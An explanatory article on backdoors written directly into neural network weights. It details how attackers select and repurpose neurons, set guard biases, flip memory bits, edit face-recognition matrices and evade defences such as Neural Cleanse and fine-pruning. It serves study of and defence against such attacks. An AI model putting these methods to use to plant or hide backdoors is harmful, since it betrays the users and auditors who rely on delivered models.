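# Backdoors written directly into neural network weights, and why defences against poisoned data miss them

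## What is a backdoor, and what changes when the attacker can edit the model itself?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger or has been altered with a secret key. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a rare word in a sentence or a change to a few digits in a form. Since 2017 researchers have mostly treated backdoors as a problem of poisoned training data, in which an attacker adds doctored examples and the model learns the backdoor from them. But someone who builds or handles the finished model can write a backdoor directly into its numerical weights, without poisoning the data.

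A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the last layer gives one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network's answers move closer to the correct labels on a large set of examples. Nobody picks the weights one by one, and it is hard to say afterwards what any particular weight is for, which leaves room to hide something in them.

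*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on data that Snoogle has not seen and finds it as accurate as promised. But Snoogle has kept a secret backdoor key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few bits, for instance in the last digits of the amount. It can sell this as a "profile-cleaning" service to people whom the bank would refuse. The bank's test would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain such a change by accident.

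Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and the clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. The attack success rate means little alone because, as Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a model that gave the attacker's answer to every input would score 100%.

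### From poisoned data to the delivered model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the classic backdoor attack in *BadNets*. They copied some of the training images for a standard handwritten-digit classifier, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy as a trigger, gave the copies wrong labels and trained the network on the mixture. They repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data, and they failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. In a variant that raised each digit's label by one, some of the first-layer filters detected the trigger.

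Their second test used American road signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

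These networks are small by current standards, but the setting, which Gu and colleagues called the model supply chain, has lasted. In it, a user receives a finished model from someone else. The user may have outsourced the training, as the bank did, or downloaded a model and adapted it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor. After retraining the last layers of a backdoored network for American signs on Swedish signs, Gu and colleagues measured 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

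That same paper's threat model already lets a malicious trainer set the network's parameters by hand, and the researchers partly did this in one experiment. They multiplied the weights feeding the neurons that responded to the trigger by 20 before passing the network on. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, and clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%. Most later work still kept to poisoning.

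Meanwhile, the supply chain has grown. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, holds more than two million of them, according to Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. They followed 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged and found 3,757 of them in open-source projects, across more than 5,000 code repositories. In the recurring code patterns they analysed, no developer checked where a model came from. The scanner flags malicious code in model files and suspicious architectures, so these figures are evidence of how little users check, not of how many edited weights are in circulation.

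The usual precautions don't protect against backdoored weights either. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that some file formats prevent a model from running malicious code when a user loads it, but don't stop the model itself from behaving maliciously. The survey also reports that Hugging Face has introduced model signing and that few people use it. Even if signing were widely adopted, a signature would only prove who published a file and that nobody had changed it since, so a dishonest publisher could still sign a backdoored model.

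### The installation channels

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) separated the goal of installing a backdoor from the method of poisoning, which earlier work had conflated with it. They changed the weights of already trained image classifiers directly, and report attack success rates of at least 96% on four datasets, with a loss of about 3% in accuracy. The method no longer requires a specialist. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write backdoors into the weights of small vision-language models without any training. However, an agent that read the weights also flagged every backdoored model.

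The list below sorts attacks by installation channel, the route by which the backdoor enters the model. It mostly follows Kaneko's list but adds architecture as a channel.

- Labels. The attacker adds or relabels training examples so that inputs with the trigger carry the attacker's answer. BadNets works this way.
- Optimised training inputs. The attacker computes the training images or texts themselves so that they carry information about the secret. Attacks that leave every label correct ("clean-label" attacks) have to work through the inputs.
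- Random numbers. Training uses random numbers, above all for the starting weights, and the attacker supplies loaded ones. The data and the training procedure can be entirely honest. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares this to rolling a loaded die, except that here it can be extremely hard to tell the die from a fair one.
- Weights. The attacker edits the finished model, as Hong and colleagues did.
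- Architecture. The attacker builds the backdoor into the wiring between the layers, where it can outlive the weights: in one experiment that Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, review, such a backdoor kept a 96.2% attack success rate after the experimenters had reset all the weights and retrained on clean data, while a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%.
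- Direct choice of the function. In some theoretical work the attacker simply picks what the model computes, provided that it agrees with an honest model on almost all inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set up the problem in this form, with no training data in it for the attacker to corrupt.

Some attacks fall between these categories. In what Hong and colleagues call code poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training code and so controls the procedure, but the weights still come from training. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) therefore count the training algorithm as a separate point of attack, alongside the data, the randomness and the model, in *Lecture 16*, notes from an MIT course.

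A poisoner can implant only what the network learns from doctored examples, which a defender with access to the data may find. Someone who edits the weights leaves no such examples and may never have seen the training data. Many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour, and while training would settle on one of them by itself, the editor can look for one that gives a defender little to notice. Kaneko argues that part of the difference is one of principle, since an attacker cannot use the labels to introduce a trigger rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples, however many labels the attacker controls.

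### Two meanings of "white-box"

In papers on attacks, "white-box" often describes the attacker. Hong and colleagues, for example, assume a white-box attacker who knows the architecture and all the weights and can change the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use the word for the auditor who inspects the delivered model, and they note in a footnote that this departs from the field's usual usage. They call a backdoor white-box undetectable if it stays hidden from an auditor who can read every weight, and black-box undetectable if it stays hidden from one who can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences, use "white-box" for both attacker and defender.

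An attacker with more power over the model can end up with a weaker guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden. Suppose Snoogle rebuilds the bank's model and adds a module that looks for a secret signature in each application. The backdoor is provably hidden from an auditor with black-box access, but one with white-box access might spot the module. Now suppose Snoogle changes only the random numbers. For certain simple networks, the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The term "white-box" describes the attacker's access in "white-box attack" but the auditor's access in "white-box undetectable", so a white-box attack may be easy to detect, and a white-box undetectable backdoor may come from an attacker who never edited a trained weight.

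### What "undetectable" means in a proof

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a backdoor undetectable in the cryptographic sense. Many other papers have called a backdoor undetectable because it got past the detectors of the day, a claim that a better detector can overturn the following year.

It concerns efficient algorithms, meaning those whose running time grows by at most some fixed factor when the size of the problem doubles. Trying every possible secret key is not efficient, because each additional bit doubles the work, and with a few hundred bits no computer would ever finish.

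Suppose a referee tosses a coin to choose between the honest training procedure and the backdooring one, runs the chosen procedure, and gives the resulting model to an auditor, who must say which procedure produced it. Guessing is right half the time. Models from the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than that. This definition compares procedures rather than individual models because honest training produces a different model each time it starts from different random weights. A claim of indistinguishability covers every efficient detector, including those not yet invented, so experiments with existing detectors could not establish it.

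Such a proof rests on a hardness assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can solve some mathematical problem. Researchers believe this assumption, and the proof shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could also solve the problem efficiently. For one of the white-box constructions, the problem is to find short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Designers of encryption meant to resist quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem, so a fast method for solving it would void the guarantee and also threaten a good deal of encryption. For a bank, the more pressing doubt is usually whether the theorem covers its model at all. Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, and most networks in use are very different.

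### Four tasks for a defender

"Defending against a backdoor" can mean at least four things, and a result about one of them often settles nothing about the others.

Detection means deciding whether a given model has a backdoor. Most of the impossibility proofs are about this task.

Reconstruction means recovering the trigger rule, the condition that decides which inputs count as triggered. Finding one trigger is not enough. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax office whose fraud detector lets a return through if the taxpayer respells the address in a certain way, such as "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street". An official who discovers that spelling can block it, but the holder of the key can give the next client a different one. Kaneko distinguishes reconstruction from detecting a backdoor, eliciting a single trigger and removing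 the behaviour, and limits the paper's theorems to reconstruction.

To catch a trigger in use, the defender must judge a single input as it arrives. The defender can examine the suspicious input, which someone auditing the model alone does not have. Christiano and colleagues studied this task because earlier proofs had shown that flagging a backdoored model beforehand can be impossible.

Removal means getting rid of the backdoor's behaviour, which does not require finding the backdoor first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare it to washing one's hands, which works whether or not there were germs on them. In a very simple case from Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, the trigger can only sit in known positions of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the user overwrites those positions with random values every time, the backdoor almost never fires. This requires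 the user to know which positions to overwrite.

An auditor may be able to do some of these tasks but not others. For example, an auditor who reads the weights of the bank's model and finds the signature module has detected the backdoor, and can use the module to recognise triggered applications. But the auditor cannot produce one, because that requires the signing key, which Snoogle never put in the model.

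The review by Abad and colleagues groups existing defences by task, and one group searches the training data for malicious examples. A user who receives only a finished model cannot carry out that search, and if the attacker edited the weights, there is nothing in the data to find. Close to 60% of the defences in the review operate on models after training, but the reviewers found that researchers had tested the vast majority of defences only against older attacks that poison the labels.

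## How is a backdoor written into a network by hand?

An attacker who edits weights needs a neuron that responds almost only to the trigger, and a strong connection from that neuron to the class the attacker wants. In a toy network, the attacker can create both by setting six numbers.

In an image of four pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), the trigger could be the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0). One neuron has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and a bias of −1.5. On the trigger, the weighted pixels add up to 2, the bias lowers the total to 0.5, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. On an all-white image, (1, 1, 1, 1), the weighted pixels add up to 0, the bias lowers the total to −1.5, and ReLU turns it into 0. The neuron's output is multiplied by a weight of 20 and added to the score of the target class, so the trigger raises that score by 20 × 0.5 = 10 and the white image adds nothing.

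Each pixel that differs from the trigger lowers the neuron's total by 1, and the trigger's total is only 0.5 above zero. So the trigger is the only one of the 16 possible black-and-white images that activates the neuron. In effect, the neuron checks whether pixels 1 and 3 are white and pixels 2 and 4 are not. Hong and colleagues show how to build the logical operations "and", "or" and "not" from single neurons in much the same way. Any rule about yes-or-no inputs can be built from these operations, so an attacker with enough spare neurons could write in a condition far more complicated than the presence of a patch of pixels.

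### Why ordinary training leaves the backdoor alone

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the network's error (the loss, $L$) changes with that weight. Let $z$ be the neuron's total before ReLU, $a$ its activation afterwards, $v$ the outgoing weight of 20 and $s$ the target class's score. For the weight $w_i$ on pixel $x_i$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\, v\, \mathrm{ReLU}'(z)\, x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\, a.$$

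On the white image, $z$ is −1.5. ReLU's slope and the activation $a$ are both 0 when $z$ is negative, so both gradients are 0, as is the gradient of the bias, whatever label the image has. Fine-tuning the network on clean images like this one therefore does not change any of the six numbers. Fine-tuning on a triggered image with its correct label would change them, because the slope is then 1 and the activation is 0.5, but the user has no such image.

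This protection is weaker when training shrinks every weight a little at each step, as many recipes do, because that would slowly wear down the connection even without a gradient. It also depends on ReLU's flat stretch, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that modern architectures increasingly use smoother functions such as GELU. With GELU, the white image would give the toy neuron an activation of about −0.1, which would lower the target score by 2, and the gradients would no longer be zero.

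### Taking over neurons in a trained network

The neurons in a real network are already in use, and adding one would change the architecture. Hong and colleagues therefore look for existing neurons that the network can do without. They set one neuron's activation to zero at a time and measure the network's accuracy on 100 to 250 ordinary samples. If the accuracy does not drop, the neuron is a candidate. Such neurons exist because some neurons respond to seemingly arbitrary patterns, and their activations hardly affect the output.

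The attacker then runs the samples through the network twice, once as they are and once with the trigger added, and compares each candidate neuron's activations. Hong and colleagues fit a bell curve to each of the two sets of activations and define the neuron's separation as 1 minus the overlap of the curves. A separation of 0 means clean and triggered inputs produce the same activations, and 1 means their ranges do not overlap. In each layer they keep the 3 to 10% of neurons with the largest separation. Even for these neurons the curves overlap a good deal, so if the attacker connected them to the target class straight away, the network would also assign many clean inputs to that class.

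To widen the gap between a neuron's activations on clean and triggered inputs, the attacker increases the weights between the chosen neurons of one layer and those of the next. Each receiving neuron adds up signals from many others, and the trigger changes only some of these signals much. Larger weights on those signals make the trigger's effect outgrow the ordinary variation in the rest. Where a neuron is more active on clean inputs than on triggered ones, the attacker flips the sign of the weights that carry its signal. The attacker continues until the separation exceeds 0.99. If the two bell curves are equally wide, their centres are then about 5.2 standard deviations apart.

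The chosen neurons still respond to clean inputs, only less strongly. The next step silences them with what Hong and colleagues call the guard bias:

$$b = -\mu - k\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's clean activations, and $k$ is roughly between 1 and 3. Suppose that clean inputs bring a neuron to 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and triggered inputs bring it to 6.6. With $k = 3$ the guard bias is −5.5. The average clean input now ends up at −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0, and the average triggered input keeps 1.1. If the bell curve fits, about 0.1% of clean inputs still activate the neuron at $k = 3$, and about 16% at $k = 1$.

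The guard bias is so named because it helps protect the backdoor during fine-tuning. Like the toy neuron, a silent neuron passes no gradient back to the weights that feed it. But the protection is less complete than in the toy network, because the network also uses the earlier layers for its ordinary task, and fine-tuning can change them through other neurons.

In the last step, the attacker raises the weights that connect the chosen neurons to the target class's score. These correspond to the weight of 20 in the toy network. To target a different class, the attacker only has to raise the weights that connect the same neurons to that class's score instead.

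### Matching filters and fitted triggers

Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide filters, or small grids of weights, across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, just as the toy neuron responds strongly when the white and black pixels of its trigger match its positive and negative weights. Hong and colleagues therefore write the trigger's pattern, for example a checkerboard, into one to three filters of the first layer.

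The second layer receives the first layer's responses rather than the pixels. Hong and colleagues therefore measure the average difference between those responses for clean and triggered images, and use it as the pattern for the next filter. They repeat this up to the last convolutional layer, then continue with the neurons in the later layers as before. Networks have room for such changes. For about 90% of the filters, disabling one while leaving the others in place reduced accuracy by at most 5%.

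For the harder image sets, they used a variant that leaves the filters unchanged. They adjusted the trigger's pixels step by step to change the activations at a chosen layer as much as possible, then edited only the layers after it. They call this a "meet-in-the-middle" attack, after a cryptographic technique that works from both ends of a problem. Adjusting the trigger resembles searching for an adversarial example, an input change that fools an unaltered network, but the trigger only has to affect an inner layer. The attacker does less editing but can no longer choose the trigger freely.

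### How well it worked

Hong and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and faces of public figures (PubFigs). The trigger was either a 4 × 4 pattern in the corner of the image or a watermark. On MNIST, the checkerboard backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images and lowered accuracy on clean images from 97% to 94%. No other backdoor lowered clean accuracy by more than three points. The lowest attack success rate was 96%, for a solid square on SVHN and a random pattern on CIFAR-10. They had to colour the SVHN square blue instead of white because some images already had a white corner. On PubFigs, the watermark worked on 99% of triggered images.

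Poisoning did about as well, with success rates of 93 to 100%, but it required much more access to data. Hong and colleagues altered 5 to 20% of the training set to make the poisoned models, or 2,500 to 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Handcrafting used 50 to 250 samples, which need not come from the training set. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, handcrafting reached 100% with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to come close. These counts don't measure total effort, since the handcrafter starts from a network that someone else has already trained. Editing the weights on a laptop took a few minutes for the smaller networks and an hour for the face network.

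The figure of at least 96% excludes some combinations of network and trigger because the trigger did not suit the network or because both poisoning and handcrafting failed. For the two largest networks, the results cover only the watermark trigger. The corners of the face network's training photographs contained nothing useful, so the network relied little on that part of an image and a trigger there had little effect.

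The method also did slightly worse when other researchers tested it. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reran it on MNIST with 10,000 training images and measured a success rate of 94.59%. The researchers were comparing it with their own attack, and handcrafting has many settings to tune, so the gap may be weak evidence about the method itself.

### Editing without any data

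The attack by Cao and colleagues needs no samples, and the toy neuron is an example of its first step. The attacker picks a neuron in the first layer at random and sets all its weights to zero except those on the pixels where the trigger will go. Each of these pixels takes its highest possible value in the trigger if its weight is positive and its lowest if its weight is negative, so the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) give the trigger (1, 0, 1, 0). The attacker then chooses the bias so that the trigger produces a small positive number λ, which is 0.5 in the toy example.

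Cao and colleagues prove that an input $x$ activates this neuron only if

$$\sum_n |w_n (x_n - \delta_n)| < \lambda,$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger and the sum runs over its pixels. In other words, the input must already contain a near copy of the trigger. Hong and colleagues had to measure how clean inputs affect a neuron, whereas here the attacker only has to know the range of possible pixel values. For a trigger of 16 pixels, with weights of at least 1 in size and λ = 1, the probability that random pixels satisfy the condition is at most about 3 in a billion. Pixels in real images are not random, so a count is more informative. Among the test images of five datasets, just one clean image activated the backdoor.

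In each later layer, the attacker uses one neuron to pass the signal on, cutting off its other inputs and amplifying the signal. At the output, the attacker raises the target class's score and lowers all the others. Cao and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate for all ten combinations of network and dataset they tried. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on the four smaller datasets, and by 2.6 to 2.7 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy falls because the attacker chooses neurons at random and sometimes takes over a useful one. On a clean image that does not activate the backdoor, the network computes exactly what it would if those neurons had been deleted.

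The path takes no input from other neurons, so the zero-gradient argument applies to the whole path. Cao and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on images that do not activate the path leaves its parameters unchanged. But a first-layer neuron connected to only 16 pixels would look unusual to an auditor with white-box access. Cao and colleagues call the backdoor "provably undetectable", but their proofs cover only certain kinds of detector, such as those that rely on a network's outputs on clean images.

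### Small changes to many weights, or a few flipped bits

Earlier attacks on finished networks still used training to find the weight changes. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, studied how small those changes can be. They continued training on clean and triggered copies of the training data and, after every step, brought each weight back to within a fixed distance of its original value. In one test, the backdoor was meant to make a classifier label a film review positive if it began with the word "trigger". With a maximum change of 0.001 per weight, this worked in 52% of cases, which is about the rate expected by chance. With 0.01 it worked in 92%, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 80.0% to 75.8%. With 0.1 it worked in 100%, and accuracy recovered to 78.9%. Under a tight limit, the attacker therefore has to give up some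 accuracy to make the backdoor work. The attack also requires the training data.

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) instead targets a model that is already running. The attack uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's main memory by repeatedly accessing certain locations. The attacker needs to know the model and have a small batch of test images (128 for CIFAR-10), but no training data. From these the attacker works out a trigger and a few changes to weights in the last layer. In a network with 88 million bits of weights, flipping 84 bits sent 92% of images containing the trigger to the target class. One flip can have a large effect because, in the 8-bit format used, flipping the leading bit shifts a weight by half its range. The model file on disk stays the same, so checking its signature would not reveal the attack. According to ID Tech Wire's *OneFlip Attack Shows How a Single Bit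 Flip Can Backdoor AI*, a more recent attack needs only one flipped bit.

### Making a face-recognition system fail on one person

Face recognition was an early target for weight edits. In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) searched for weight changes that made a network accept an impostor more often without changing its error rates for legitimate users. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) report in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* that this attack's success rate averaged only about 37%. Their own method replaces the search with a single matrix multiplication.

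The attacked systems turn each photograph into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the experiments, and treat two photographs as the same person if the angle between their vectors is small enough. Photographs of one person form a narrow cone of vectors around some direction $v$. To hide that person, the attacker multiplies the network's last weight matrix by $P = I - vv^{\top}$ (with $v$ scaled to length 1), which removes the component along $v$ from every vector. For example, if $v$ is the first axis, two photographs with the vectors (0.98, 0.2, 0) and (0.98, 0, 0.2) start about 16 degrees apart. The edit leaves (0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2), which are 90 degrees apart, so the system now treats them as different people. Other people's vectors mostly point in quite different directions, so they lose very little.

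The same operation can make two people look like one. If their directions are $v_1$ and $v_2$, the attacker removes the component along $v_1 - v_2$, which moves both to the midpoint. The merged cone is wider than the original ones, so the attacker also stretches the space along the cone's axis to bring the photographs closer together again.

These edits need only photographs of the targeted people. When Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities, one per model, the system failed to match 97.0 to 98.3% of pairs of photographs of the same celebrity, and its accuracy on other people fell by at most 0.1 percentage points from 99.35%. With all ten hidden in one model, the failure rate was at least 96.4% for each celebrity, and accuracy on other people was 98.87%. Several attackers could therefore edit the same model one after another without knowing of each other. Merging was less reliable. It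 worked for 94.8% of photograph pairs on a standard benchmark, but only 67.5 to 77.5% on a benchmark with similar-looking strangers, which requires a stricter matching threshold.

The person's face serves as the trigger, so nobody has to add anything to the photographs. But anyone who tests the system on that person will probably notice the fault. The multiplication also leaves a trace by lowering the rank of the matrix, although Zehavi and colleagues describe a variant that restores the rank. It is less clear how well the edit works on other systems. Bowditch et al. (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that it works less well on several leading pretrained systems, whose vectors lie close to a smaller subspace, and proposed a workaround for the attacker.

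### Newer image models

Cao and colleagues left transformers, the architecture behind large language models, to future work. Eggen and colleagues have since edited a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, which is a transformer that classifies images. They reason that a network that can tell two classes apart must contain an internal direction leading from one to the other. They estimate this direction from samples of the two classes, amplify it in a single layer near the output, and compute a change to the input that pushes an image along it. The edit does not require the full training set, but it does require some control over training, because they insert an extra layer beforehand and merge it into the output layer afterwards.

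In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with pretrained classifiers, including Vision Transformers. They change a small number of weights and add random noise meant to hide the changes. Their proof of undetectability compares the result with honest networks that also have random noise added to their weights. Their attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was above 93%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points.

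## Why do defences built for poisoned data fail against it?

To detect or remove a backdoor, a defender needs some trace of it in the training data, the network's behaviour or its weights. A handcrafted backdoor leaves no trace in the data. It does leave traces in the behaviour and the weights, but the attacker can often keep them faint by setting the weights directly. Hong and colleagues tested their edited networks against most of the main kinds of defence. Some defences failed because the attack used no poisoned data, and others because of a choice that an attacker who poisons data could also have made.

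### Nothing to find in the data

Some defences filter suspicious examples out of the training set. Others change the training procedure so that a few odd examples cannot influence the network much. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, groups these separately and adds a third group for defences that work on a finished model. It divides attackers into those who poison the data and those who also control the training, so it omits those who edit the weights afterwards. A user could clean the training set perfectly, supervise every training step and still receive a backdoored network if someone edits its weights before delivery. Hong and colleagues therefore tested only defences that work on a finished model. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also notes that tampering with weights bypasses any cleaning of the data.

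Two well-known filters use the trained network itself to find the poisoned examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry start from the fact that all poisoned images share the trigger. At an inner layer, the trigger shifts their activations in roughly the same direction. The defender takes all training images with a given label and finds the direction $v_1$ along which their activations vary most. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes the method, each image's score is its projection onto that direction,

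$$s_j = |(h_j - \bar{h}) \cdot v_1|,$$

where $h_j$ is the image's list of activations and $\bar{h}$ is the average over the class. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the images carry a trigger that shifts them by 10. The variance along the trigger's direction is then 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 5.75, so $v_1$ points that way. A poisoned image scores about 9.5 and a clean one about 1. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough for a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered images. After removing the images that this method flagged, Tran and colleagues brought the error rate on triggered images to within 1% of a clean network's.

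*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also describes a defence for poisoned training sets. The defender clusters the activations with a standard algorithm, removes or relabels the group that contains the triggered inputs, and retrains the network (University of Idaho, *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks*, 2023).

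Both methods need triggered examples among the data. Without them, the variance along the trigger's direction in the example above is 1, the same as in every other direction. The defender also has no triggered inputs to run through the edited network. Such inputs would probably give a strong signal, because Hong and colleagues deliberately widen the gap between the network's activations on clean and triggered inputs.

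A careful poisoner can also get past these filters. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash made poisoned images whose activations lay close to those of clean ones. They then ran the spectral method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let it flag 135. For most of the class pairs they tried, it caught none of the poisoned images, and at best it caught almost half.

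### Searching for the trigger

A user who has only the finished network and some clean images can search for the trigger itself, which is called trigger inversion. The best-known method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They reason that a trigger is a shortcut, since one small patch sends images of every other class to the target class. For each class $t$, the defender uses gradients to search for the smallest patch $\delta_t$ that sends nearly all other images to $t$. If the network has a backdoor with trigger $T$ for that class, then

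$$|\delta_t| \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} |\delta_i|.$$

The defender then looks for a class with an unusually small patch. The anomaly index of a class is the distance between its patch size and the median size, divided by the typical deviation from the median. The defender treats a class with an unusually small patch and an index above 2 as backdoored. If the median patch has 60 pixels, the typical deviation is 12 pixels and one class needs only 16 pixels, that class has an index of 44/12, or about 3.7.

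None of this requires poisoning, and Wang and colleagues explicitly include backdoors added after training. But the "≪" can fail, because it assumes that the attacker chose a small trigger. Hong and colleagues chose larger ones and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each of their handcrafted MNIST networks. When the checkerboard trigger was larger than 12 × 12 pixels, or 18% of the image, the detection rate was at most 10%, while the backdoor worked on more than 98% of triggered images. The search also looks for patches that work at least 99% of the time. When Hong and colleagues let the success rate of an 8 × 8 trigger drop to 93%, Neural Cleanse never detected the backdoor.

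A poisoner could use a large trigger too, or accept a lower success rate, so this result is not evidence that handcrafted backdoors are harder to find. Neural Cleanse also misses many trained-in backdoors. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,200 networks with such backdoors. Neural Cleanse caught all 20 on MNIST, which had simple patch triggers, but only 45% overall, and it wrongly flagged 14% of clean networks. The poisoned CIFAR-10 networks in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) had indices of 1.65 and 0.81, both below the threshold. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), Neural Cleanse missed a backdoor built into the architecture.

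Another experiment by Hong and colleagues is a fairer comparison, because the poisoned and handcrafted networks had triggers of the same size, 4 × 4 pixels. They used a different search method to reconstruct patches from each network and pasted these onto the test images. In fully connected networks, whose neurons each take input from the whole previous layer, patches from the poisoned networks worked on 44 to 97% of images and patches from the handcrafted ones on 13 to 19%. Chance would be about 10%, because there were ten classes. In convolutional networks, the gap was smaller on SVHN, at 44 to 47% against 20 to 23%, and disappeared on CIFAR-10 because the search failed on both the poisoned and the handcrafted networks.

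Editing can make the search harder because ReLU's output is flat for negative inputs. A network that has learned its trigger from examples probably responds a little to a half-correct patch, and the search can follow that response towards the full trigger. In the four-pixel toy network, a slight change to the white image leaves the backdoor neuron at zero, so the gradient gives the search no direction. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for their own attack. If a detector uses only gradients at inputs that do not activate the backdoor path, it produces the same result as it would if the neurons on that path were deleted. The proof does not cover a search that happens to reach an input close to the trigger.

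The poisoned networks tended to misclassify adversarial examples as the attacker's target class, which could reveal the backdoor, but the handcrafted networks showed no such bias. The handcrafted networks also classified 4 to 47 percentage points more of the adversarial examples correctly, so a buyer who ran this common robustness test might prefer the backdoored network.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

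A defender may try to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg assume that a backdoor occupies neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. The defender deletes the least active neurons, then fine-tunes the network to recover lost accuracy. This reduced the attack success rate to zero for most backdoors with a fixed target class, but only from 99% to 29% for a traffic-sign attack that aimed to cause any misclassification.

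Hong and colleagues avoided filters that are barely active on clean images, because pruning removes those first. After writing a pattern into a filter, they pruned the network, and if this removed the filter, they chose another. To test the defence, they then pruned the last convolutional layer until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The handcrafted backdoors still worked on at least 81% of triggered images.

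Plain fine-tuning retrained the networks for five passes over the whole test set. It reduced the success rate of the handcrafted backdoors by about 11% and that of the poisoned ones by up to 16%. The table compares both defences on the convolutional networks.

| Dataset and trigger | After fine-tuning: poisoned | After fine-tuning: handcrafted | After fine-pruning: poisoned | After fine-pruning: handcrafted |
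|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 97% | 98% | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN, random pattern | 97% | 97% | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 82% | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 85% | 89% | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 96% | 92% | 98% | 81% |

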